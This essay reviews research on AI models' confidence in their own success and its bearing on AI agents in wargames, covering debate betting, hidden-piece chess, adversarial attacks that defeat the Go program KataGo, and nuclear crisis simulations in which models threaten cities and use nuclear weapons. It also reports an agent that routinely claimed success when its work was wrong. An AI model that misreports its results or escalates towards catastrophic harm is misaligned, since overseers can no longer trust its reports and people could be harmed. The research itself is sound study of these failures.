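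Coding agents also get much clearer feedback about whether a program runs than about whether it does the right thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in a company's business software and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. The software produced an error message if the agent misspelt a field but not if it broke company policy. The study suggests that training on code had taught the agent to consider a job finished once the program ran. If so, an agent in a wargame could assume an order is good because the simulation accepts it.

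Kaddour and colleagues considered whether models favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident whichever one had written the repair, so favouritism doesn't explain the general overconfidence.

Variengien suggests that models may underestimate themselves because they keep no record of their training results that they can consult later. A model may solve huge numbers of difficult tasks during training, but still base its picture of itself mostly on text about earlier, weaker models. This fits the low scores that new models assign themselves, but it would not explain why models expect to succeed at tasks they fail.

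### What training for better estimates teaches

Training can correct much of the error, at least on familiar tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent attempted each task several times and stated its confidence at every step. Hathidara rewarded it for confidence that matched the result, using rules that, like the Brier score, favour honest probabilities. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

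The agent had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it. It could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. A wargame agent trained in a similar way might learn that invasions across water usually fail, but not detect that a particular invasion was going wrong.

Yax and colleagues found another limit when they trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their real accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how often a model would give the same answer if asked repeatedly. This consistency is a useful clue to accuracy, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will be confident in it. A model calibrated on coding tasks could likewise be consistently wrong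 about a war, and its stated confidence would not reveal the error.

Models may also contain information about their chances that they don't state. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the internal activity of three small models to predict whether they would complete coding and database tasks. This worked better than methods based on the text the models produced. If it also worked in a simulated crisis, researchers could use it to check a model's claims about its strength.

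### Forecasting the world and forecasting oneself

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professionals. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), reports a statistical tie between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. This is a much better result than most tests of self-prediction have found, although matching professionals doesn't mean the systems are perfectly calibrated.

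The contrast comes partly from how researchers run the tests. The forecasting comparison used a team of the best systems, while in most studies of self-prediction, researchers ask one model for one number. A forecaster can also look up news reports, historical frequencies and other people's predictions, but a new model has no published record of its own successes and failures. The formula that corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's average error worked by using such a record.

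An AI system could therefore forecast a war between two other countries well but still overrate its own chances when it commands one of the armies. Showing the system its record from earlier wargames might reduce this error if the new opponent and rules were similar enough to the earlier ones.

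## Can models judge their chances against an opponent?

When two language models debate each other, only one can win, so they can't both be likely to win. Between February and May 2025, Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates among ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models argued six policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 that it would win. Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, so each placed its first bet before seeing the other's case.

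The models' average confidence was 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended above 75%. All ten models started above 50% on average, from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small DeepSeek model. Some then changed their estimates far more than others. For example, Gemma 3 rose from 68% to 88%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65% to 64%. Larger and more capable models were no less overconfident than the others.

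### What calibrated debaters would have bet

Sixty debates have 120 debaters and 60 winners, so if the debaters are calibrated, their average bet matches the share who win, which is 50%. This is true even if some of the ten models in the experiment are much better than others. If a model wins 73% of its debates, it should bet 73, and its opponents, who win the other 27%, should bet 27 on average.

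An advantage for one side of the motion wouldn't justify the high bets either. A panel of AI judges ruled for the side opposing the motion in 72% of the debates. A debater who knew this could reasonably bet 72 when opposing a motion, but should bet 28 when proposing one.

The rise in confidence is also a mistake. As a debate goes on, the winning side should become more confident and the losing side less confident. Among calibrated debaters, these changes cancel out, and average confidence stays at 50% in every round. Each model bet after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both sides could reasonably expect to win a single debate. This can't explain a high average across many debates.

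Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, which rules out any difference in ability. They told each model that its opponent was an equally competent copy. The models' confidence in winning still began at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%, and 35% of these debates ended with both sides above 75%.

In another version, the prompt added that facing a copy meant a chance of exactly 50%. The opening bets then averaged 50.0%, though GPT-4o mini bet 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 36%. Average confidence still rose to 57.1% by the end, but no debate ended with both sides above 75%. The models could evidently use the right number when given it, but most had not worked it out from the fact that they were equally matched.

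In a third version, each copy could see the other's bets. Average confidence rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, almost the same as when the bets were private. The meaning of this result is unclear because the paper describes this version as omitting the 50% figure, but the prompt in its appendix includes it. If the appendix is right, the models disregarded the stated odds when their opponent could see their bets, perhaps to bluff.

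People overrate their chances in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the models' opening bets against other models. Many students must therefore have put their chance of winning below 50%, which few models did.

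### What this confidence would do to a negotiation

Under the bargaining condition, two opponents whose estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100% can settle only if the combined cost of war is at least as large as the excess. If two states were as confident as the debaters were after their opening speeches, their estimates would add up to about 146%, so they could settle only if the combined cost of war was at least 46% of the value of what they were disputing. The table gives the same calculation for the other versions of the experiment, including two in which Prasad and Nguyen tried to make the models less confident.

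| Debate | Opening confidence | Closing confidence | Combined cost of war needed for a settlement (opening) | Combined cost needed (closing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 46% | 67% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 28% | 50% |
| Copies that can see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 27% | 48% |
| Copies told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 28% | 41% |
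| Models told to consider how they could lose | 67.0% | 70.1% | 34% | 40% |
| Copies told that their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 14% |

In most of the earlier examples, each side lost 10% of what was at stake by going to war, or 20% combined. With losses of that size, only the copies that knew their odds could have settled.

Blainey thought that fighting brings peace closer by showing both sides who is stronger. The debates instead left the two sides disagreeing more about their chances than they had at the start. If models behaved the same way in a war, they would find the war harder to end than to avoid. However, a debater gets no sign that it is losing as clear as an army's loss of half its territory.

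Telling a model that it faced a highly skilled debater had almost no effect on its opening bet, which averaged 63.9% instead of 64.1%. A model that was estimating its relative strength should have lowered its bet. The opening bets may therefore depend more on how models usually express confidence than on the opponent. Confidence later rose by 6.7 points with the warning, compared with 11.1 without it. Asking the models to consider how they could lose limited the rise to about 3 points.

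### How much a debate resembles a conflict

All ten models are now old. A newer one might well rate the chances of two identical debaters as equal. The experiment would be cheap to repeat, since the debates cost about $13 in total.

Prasad and Nguyen could not establish which models were the better debaters. Their six AI judges all agreed on only 38% of the debates, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The finding that the models were overconfident as a group still holds, because it depends only on each debate having one winner. But it is unclear which models overrated themselves most, or whether a model bet more on the debates it won.

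The format may also have raised the models' confidence. The rebuttal instructions required sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and each model placed its bet after writing them. It may have been persuaded by its own text, which would explain why thinking about defeat helped. An agent that had just drafted the case for an invasion might be overconfident for the same reason, and might avoid this by estimating its chances before arguing for anything.

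The models also could not settle, and they lost nothing if their bets were wrong. They had no record of earlier debates, whereas a model in a simulated war would usually know at least the size of both armies. That information could make its estimate more accurate or give it more material for an optimistic case.

### Being sure of what the opponent is hiding

A debater can read most of what its opponent has written, but a military commander has to guess where the enemy's forces are. *Confident at the moment of action* (August 2026) tests this kind of guess with a chess variant called Regent Chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, which is the king at first. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly make any other piece the Regent, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model being tested chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the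 Regent. The software recorded every change of Regent, so the study could compare these probabilities with the truth after the game.

The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games against a simple chess program. It captured 62 pieces after giving each at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. A calibrated model would have been right about 31 or more times, but this one was right once.

That figure partly reflects players' choice to capture exposed pieces, which are less likely than others to be the Regent. A model could therefore be calibrated across all the pieces it named and still be overconfident about the ones it captured, just as a government can look overconfident if a historian studies only the wars it fought. But the model could see which pieces were exposed and should have taken this into account. The study also scored the model's beliefs about every piece it named, captured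 or not, once the Regent could be something other than the king. The model still did worse than if it had given every enemy piece the same probability.

It may have been impossible to do much better than that. A purpose-built tracking program with access to the game's internal records did not reliably beat equal probabilities either. The chess program's choice of a new Regent was fairly predictable, but the timing of the transfers was close to random. The model should therefore have spread its probabilities thinly over many pieces instead of being confident. This error is called overprecision. A commander who was equally sure of the enemy's position would stop looking elsewhere.

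The result of 1 in 62 is a poor guide to other models. The study used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it was cheap, and a separate benchmark had ranked it the worst calibrated of fifteen models. The other models did better, although their results come from very few captures.

| Model | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
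| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with more room to reason | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could even be well calibrated, if its confidence was usually close to 50%. Eight captures are too few to tell.

A model can also be wrong about where the Regent is without overrating its chance of winning, which the study did not measure. In one game, the model put a 70% probability on the Regent being on one square, 20% on another and none on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent.

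### Whether models rank themselves too highly

A model could also overrate its chances by underestimating its opponents. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested for this with a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the other players choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which is the best guess when everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same. A low guess therefore suggests that the player expects its opponents to reason well.

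Kim gave the game to 28 models, 50 times with each of three descriptions of the opponents: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". The more advanced models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans, and some guessed lower still when the prompt said "AI models like you". Kim concludes that these 21 models rank themselves as the most rational, followed by other AIs and then humans.

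The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weak. A model's median guess was lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models" in only 8 of the 21 cases. The mean guess was lower in 20, but the average difference was only one or two points out of 100. A low guess against similar models also doesn't show that a model expects to beat them. If it guesses 0 because it thinks they will all guess 0, it expects a tie.

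The models' low opinion of human players looks roughly accurate. A guess of 20 is the best choice if the average is 30, and people commonly guess between 22 and 33. If anything, the models thought too highly of each other. Based on the averages Kim reports, the 28 models guessed 8.6 on average when told they were playing other AIs, so the best guess in that group was about 6. The twelve models that typically guessed 0 would have lost to a guess of 6. Overrating a rival's reasoning is closer to timidity than to overconfidence, though mistakes in a guessing game may not carry over to a war.

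Assigning a model a role can also change how highly it rates itself. Xu and colleagues had three older models predict their scores on science questions while playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as experts and less confident as laymen, but they answered about equally well in every role. Casting a model as a brilliant general might similarly raise its confidence without improving its strategy. Wargame designers often assign such roles, so this effect is worth testing for.

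### Models' preference for their own work

Models that judge answers also tend to prefer their own, but sometimes their own answers are better. To separate bias from accurate judgment, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with known correct answers. Five models answered the questions, and each then chose between its own answers and those of the other models, without labels showing who wrote which. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong.

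DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three larger models at answering, judged that it had won 73% of its comparisons. It had won 66%, so 16 of the 23 points by which it rated itself above an even record were justified. The weaker models underrated themselves and often preferred another model's reasoning when their own answer was correct.

This can be true even though the small model in the command-line tests by Suvarna and colleagues overestimated its success far more than the large one did. Most tests are hard for a weak model, so, like Moore and Healy's students on hard quizzes, it may overestimate its own success and still rate its rivals as better. If so, it might be less likely to start a fight than its overconfidence on solo tasks suggests. Nobody has yet asked the same models for both kinds of estimate before a contest.

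Models preferred their own answers partly because they recognised the style. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a model's wrong answer with synonyms, the model became less likely to choose it. They then rewrote the rival's answer in the judging model's style, expecting the preference to shrink further, but it grew. With no difference in style left, the models apparently chose whichever answer they agreed with. Judges probably can't avoid this completely, since a model that gave an answer because it seemed right will usually judge it right again.

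The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is some evidence that the newest models would be overrating themselves if they assumed they did such tasks as well as an employee.

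An agent that overrated its own work might reject a better plan from a human adviser. That could lead to a bad decision about war even if the agent estimated its country's strength correctly. But predicting a contest is harder than choosing between two finished pieces of work, because a state can't compare its own war plan with its rival's.

### Strong players that lose to weak ones

A player that judges its general ability correctly can still badly misjudge its chances against a particular opponent. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, yet they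 lost to human amateurs.

KataGo continually estimates its chance of winning from the current position, which is the kind of self-assessment that matters in a conflict. But it learned to do this by playing against itself, so its estimate is in effect its chance of beating another KataGo from that position. In an even game that is about 50%, while its real chance against the programs trained to beat it was below 3%. The estimate could be perfectly calibrated for the games KataGo trained on and still be useless against these programs.

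The first successful attack exploited the way a game of Go ends. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass. The attacking program tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, then passed as well and won. This worked almost every time when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and could still work when KataGo looked ahead very little.

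Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. This attacker exploited a different weakness: it got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and leave the whole ring open to capture. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead, and 96% when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move. Against the original KataGo examining 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games.

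Training KataGo to defend against the attack did not remove the weakness. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. A program can therefore be much stronger than nearly all its opponents, or spend longer computing each move, and still lose to an unexpected attack like this one.

These results also show why a single rating can't predict who would win. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacking program, which beats KataGo. Military strength may work similarly: a guerrilla force that would lose a conventional battle can exhaust a much larger army. An agent that relied only on its average record would overestimate its chances against an opponent that had prepared for it.

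The attackers needed no special moves, but they needed a copy of KataGo to practise against. Language models are very different programs, and these experiments don't show that their weaknesses are as severe. Still, a state that relied on a publicly available model would give its rivals the same opportunity to practise. If the state tested the model only in wargames against copies of itself, the model might never face the strategy that would defeat it. The estimate of its chances would then be too high, and no amount of calibration on those games could reveal why.

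## Does a model's stated confidence guide its actions?

Overconfidence can lead a model to fight only if its estimate of success affects what it does. If a model attacks whether it puts its chance at 40% or 90%, correcting the estimate won't stop it from attacking. Experiments on this question seem to conflict. In some, models act largely in line with their stated confidence, while in others they take risks that their own estimates don't justify.

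### The threshold for acting

Suppose an agent gains 1 if an attack succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, and gets nothing if it holds back. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking yields *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. More generally, if the loss from failure is λ times the gain from success, the agent should act only when its chance of success is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 91% when the loss is ten times as large, and 99% when it is a hundred times as large.

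An agent might state an 85% chance of success when its real chance is 70%. Correcting the estimate prevents the attack if the agent requires an 80% chance before attacking, but not if it requires only 60%.

### Decisions that match stated confidence

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Each model received nine offers in a row and learned the result of each accepted contract before seeing the next offer. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, using tasks that gave each model an even chance of success. Accepting every offer or none would therefore earn zero on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per offer.

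All the models kept overestimating their chances of success, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and made almost no profit. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

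To see whether the model's decisions followed its estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time. In each group, they found the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions.

The thresholds also imply how much each model values money. At its threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars, and *p* is its threshold at that point, then

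*p* *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

For example, suppose a model that has made no money accepts only contracts it rates above 60%. If having nothing is worth 0 to it and having $1 is worth 1, the equation gives owing $1 a value of −1.5, so the model treats losing a dollar as one and a half times as bad as gaining a dollar is good. Repeating the calculation at each level of wealth gives the model's whole utility function. Every model was risk-averse, meaning it wanted better than even odds before betting a dollar to win a dollar.

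Barkan and colleagues call the decisions approximately rational because the models kept to their thresholds and their utility rose with wealth. Only the first finding is evidence of rationality. The equation makes the value of the next dollar equal to (1 − *p*)/*p* times the value of the last one, so utility rises with wealth for any threshold between 0 and 100%. Even the first finding is weak evidence for a model that accepts nearly every offer, because always predicting acceptance would be almost as accurate as using its threshold.

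Risk aversion may explain why some models took far fewer risks after only a small fall in confidence. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at about 80% on most contracts and accepts those above 75%. If a few failures lower its estimates by 10 points, it will decline most of the contracts it used to accept. The models may also have raised their thresholds, because the prompt told them to be "more judicious" after failing.

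Sonnet 3.5 accepted about the right number of contracts because its caution offset its overconfidence. If researchers had corrected its overconfidence without reducing its caution, it would have declined contracts worth accepting. A risk-averse state that overrates its army could similarly become too timid if it learned its true strength.

The models gave their estimate and decision in the same reply, so they may have chosen the estimate to fit the decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, the decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once the probability is known. The decisions did help, but only slightly for the strongest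 models.

### Penalties that models ignore

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions ranging from school maths to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. A correct answer gained 1 point, abstaining left the score unchanged, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt, up to 100.

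The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence also stayed the same, which is correct because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models should have required more confidence before answering as the penalty grew. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the penalty was at least 10 points, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, although answering was worthwhile only above 91%. It made the choice its stated confidence implied just 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference to any of them.

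Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if software had applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. All ten would have done better on Humanity's Last Exam. Dividing points by 1 + λ makes scores comparable across penalties. On that scale, GPT-5 nano's average score at high penalties would have risen from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

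Even if Gemini 3 Flash had applied the threshold, it would have lost points because it was overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 0.50. A calibrated agent that applied the threshold would not lose points on average, because it would answer only when it could expect to gain. Better estimates would have helped Gemini 3 Flash little without a rule for using them, because it was answering nearly every question anyway.

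### Good beliefs and poor moves

A model's moves can also contradict what it believes about an opponent. For example, one model won a game of Regent Chess by capturing a piece it had ruled out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for this mismatch in three older models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played poker, a word game with a hidden impostor, and a simple game in which two players repeatedly choose A or B.

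In the simple game, the opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for this probability and also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the probability from a model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the models' answers, so the models' internal activity contained information that was missing from their answers.

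The models used little of this information when they chose their moves. Choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have increased the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The models could also have done better by acting on their stated probabilities.

Some of these mistakes, though, were not failures to use a belief. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the other action has failed to compare the payoffs, and a more accurate belief about its opponent would not help. The models also favoured actions labelled A, and the prompt told them to reply with a single letter. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

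*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's actions matched its beliefs more closely when it reasoned before acting. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They measured how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given that belief. The average loss was 0.467 when it moved without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

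This improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid, since the probe identified the model's exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but walked into it anyway. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions.

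### Changing beliefs inside a model

Researchers can test whether a belief causes a choice by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether the choice changes too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Gemma 3 27B, which could answer multiple-choice questions or abstain. The researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the difference on new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of the questions. This rose to 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence as far as they could, and fell to 7% when they raised it.

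Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on Gemma is the most direct evidence that confidence affects risk-taking. However, their intervention may have acted partly on Gemma's willingness to abstain, because they measured confidence by how much more probability it gave to its best answer than to abstaining. They also found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for the probabilities the models gave to the answers.

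Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, changed how strongly a model represented one of two competing answers. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of France is New York, then ask for the capital. They then amplified the model's internal representation of whichever city it had rejected. The table compares the results with those of similar interventions in the two studies of belief-action gaps.

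| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | The internal representation of a rejected answer | The model's preference moved towards that answer in 67–85% of cases |
| Sobotka and colleagues | The internal belief about the opponent's strategy | Play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of the simple game |
| Okcu and colleagues | Internal activity associated with a particular move | The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as after a random change |
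| Okcu and colleagues | The written reasoning, by adding a sentence in favour of the second-choice move | The model switched to that move in 62.5–100% of cases, less often when it was surer of another |

The success rates for internal changes are closer than they look. Steinmetz Yalon et al. and Sobotka et al. counted any movement in the right direction as a success, which would happen half the time by chance. Okcu et al. counted only a switch to the intended move. They also changed only the end of the reasoning, while Steinmetz Yalon et al. intervened repeatedly as the model reasoned.

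None of the beliefs in the table is an estimate of the model's own chance of success. Making a model believe that the capital is New York changes its answer, but this doesn't show that lowering its confidence in victory would make it hold back.

### Why the results differ

The findings of Barkan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are compatible because the studies varied different things. Barkan and colleagues always offered $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. A model could stick to a confidence threshold, accepting the contracts it felt surest about, and still fail to raise that threshold when a failure would cost $100.

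The wording of the prompt also matters. Barkan and colleagues told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, while Wang and colleagues asked models for their "best answer" and their confidence in it, which may have encouraged them to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, GPT-4o abstained too readily. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma 3 rarely abstained with the same prompt, but with one of twenty paraphrases it always abstained when the threshold was 100%. A model that ignores its confidence under one prompt may therefore use it under another, although the extra instruction Wang and colleagues tried did not help.

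The models in the contract experiment could also see their losses accumulate, whereas those in Wang and colleagues' experiment answered each question separately and never learned whether they had been wrong. Failures made some models more cautious, but GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to them.

More capable models seem to make decisions that better match their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of survey experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and described the stakes as a required probability, as penalties for different errors, or as a bet.

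For the strongest models, a single number representing the model's belief in each case predicted most of its answers, and one stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted its decisions to the stakes roughly as instructed, regardless of how the prompt described them. Weaker models often required more confidence when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet.

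Capability can't explain the whole conflict, since the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were no newer than those in Wang and colleagues' study. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of only 5% to 33%. These suit decisions such as ordering a medical test, where acting wrongly does little harm but failing to act could do a lot. An agent considering a war that could be disastrous may need a threshold above 90%, the range in which Wang and colleagues' models did worst. Smolin and Wilder did not test whether GPT-5.6 Terra handles such high thresholds well.

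### What this implies for aggression

If a model attacks only when its estimated chance of victory exceeds a threshold, correcting its overconfidence will have the greatest effect when its estimates are just above that threshold. Suppose it requires a 60% chance of victory and overestimates its chances by 20 points. Correcting this would lower an estimate of 70% to 50% and prevent the attack, but an estimate of 95% would fall only to 75%, and the model would still attack. A modest improvement in calibration could therefore make one model much less aggressive without changing how another behaves.

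If a model ignores the cost of failure, better calibration would help only if something other than the model applied the threshold. Software could block an attack whenever the model's stated chance of success was too low, much as Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to exam answers. But if the model were overconfident, the software would still allow some bad attacks, so the model's estimates would need correcting too.

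A model that misreads the payoffs or prefers whichever action is labelled A could become either more or less aggressive, and better calibration would correct neither problem. A model might also assess itself accurately and still show no restraint, a possibility raised by the nuclear wargames in the next section.

The timing of the estimate may also matter. In the grid game, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In a smaller sample, they also asked it about its surroundings at each point. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. If a model planning a war also settles on a move this early, an estimate it writes at the end may only justify a decision it has already made, and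 correcting the estimate would come too late to change that decision.

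## What simulated crises show about misjudgment and escalation

In a simulated crisis, researchers can compare what a model expected its opponent to do with what the model then did. Payne's nuclear crisis game allows this comparison on every turn, and its results do not fit well with the view that overconfidence leads to escalation. The model that forecast its opponents best also chose options at the nuclear end of the escalation ladder most often. Yet models that were sure a losing opponent would hold back suffered some of the heaviest defeats.

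### A forecast before every move

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. (Here "Claude" means Claude Sonnet 4 and "Gemini" means Gemini 3 Flash, unless another version is named.) The two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. Every turn, the software showed each side how the forces compared, for example that it had 39% of the total conventional power and 57% of the nuclear power. A side won outright by taking a five-point territorial lead. If neither did, the side ahead at the end won.

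Each turn went from reflection to forecast to decision. In the decision phase, the model chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Payne passed the text of each phase to the next and required the model to explain its action in light of its forecast. Because the forecast came first, the model can't have written it to excuse a decision it had already recorded. However, a model already inclined to escalate might forecast an aggressive opponent to fit that inclination.

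### The best forecaster was not the most restrained

Payne's ladder of actions runs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full conventional assault scores 80 and a limited nuclear strike 450. In the table, the average error is how far the forecast was from the opponent's actual action, in either direction. A positive bias means the model underestimated its opponent's aggression. The last two columns show how often each model reached a given level in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself.

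| Model | Average error | Bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% | 64% | 36% |

Misjudging opponents does not seem to be the main reason the models escalated. Claude made the smallest errors in judging its opponents, with almost no bias, but crossed the nuclear threshold most often. GPT-5.2 was too optimistic, expecting opponents to do less than they did, and it crossed the threshold least often.

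The rules help explain why optimism was associated with restraint. Territory moved towards the side that escalated further. A model that expects a conventional assault (80) can therefore gain ground with deep conventional strikes (90), but one that expects a limited nuclear strike (450) has to go above 450. A model that underestimates how far its opponent will escalate will tend to choose too mild an action and lose ground, as GPT-5.2 did. In the bargaining theory of war, the same mistake has the opposite effect, because a state that expects its rival to back down demands more.

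Gemini made the reverse error. It overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 points on average, which Payne thinks may explain why it responded so aggressively to threats. If so, misjudgment did cause escalation, but making Gemini less confident would not have corrected the error, because the error was pessimism about its opponents.

The ranking of the three models is fragile, however. Neighbouring conventional actions are mostly 10 points apart and nuclear ones as much as 150, so the same one-step mistake produces a far larger error against an opponent that has gone nuclear. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125. That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts and left little room for large underestimates. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been more optimistic about its other opponents than it was on average.

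The figures for tactical nuclear use may also be too high. They appear to count every action scoring 450 or more, and a threat to destroy the enemy's cities scores 850 even if no weapon goes off. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat without the nuclear threshold having been crossed. Claude favoured this threat, and once described it as staying below actual nuclear use. If all three cases were Claude's, and it took no other action scoring 450 or more in those games, its count would fall from 12 appearances to 9, the same as GPT-5.2's.

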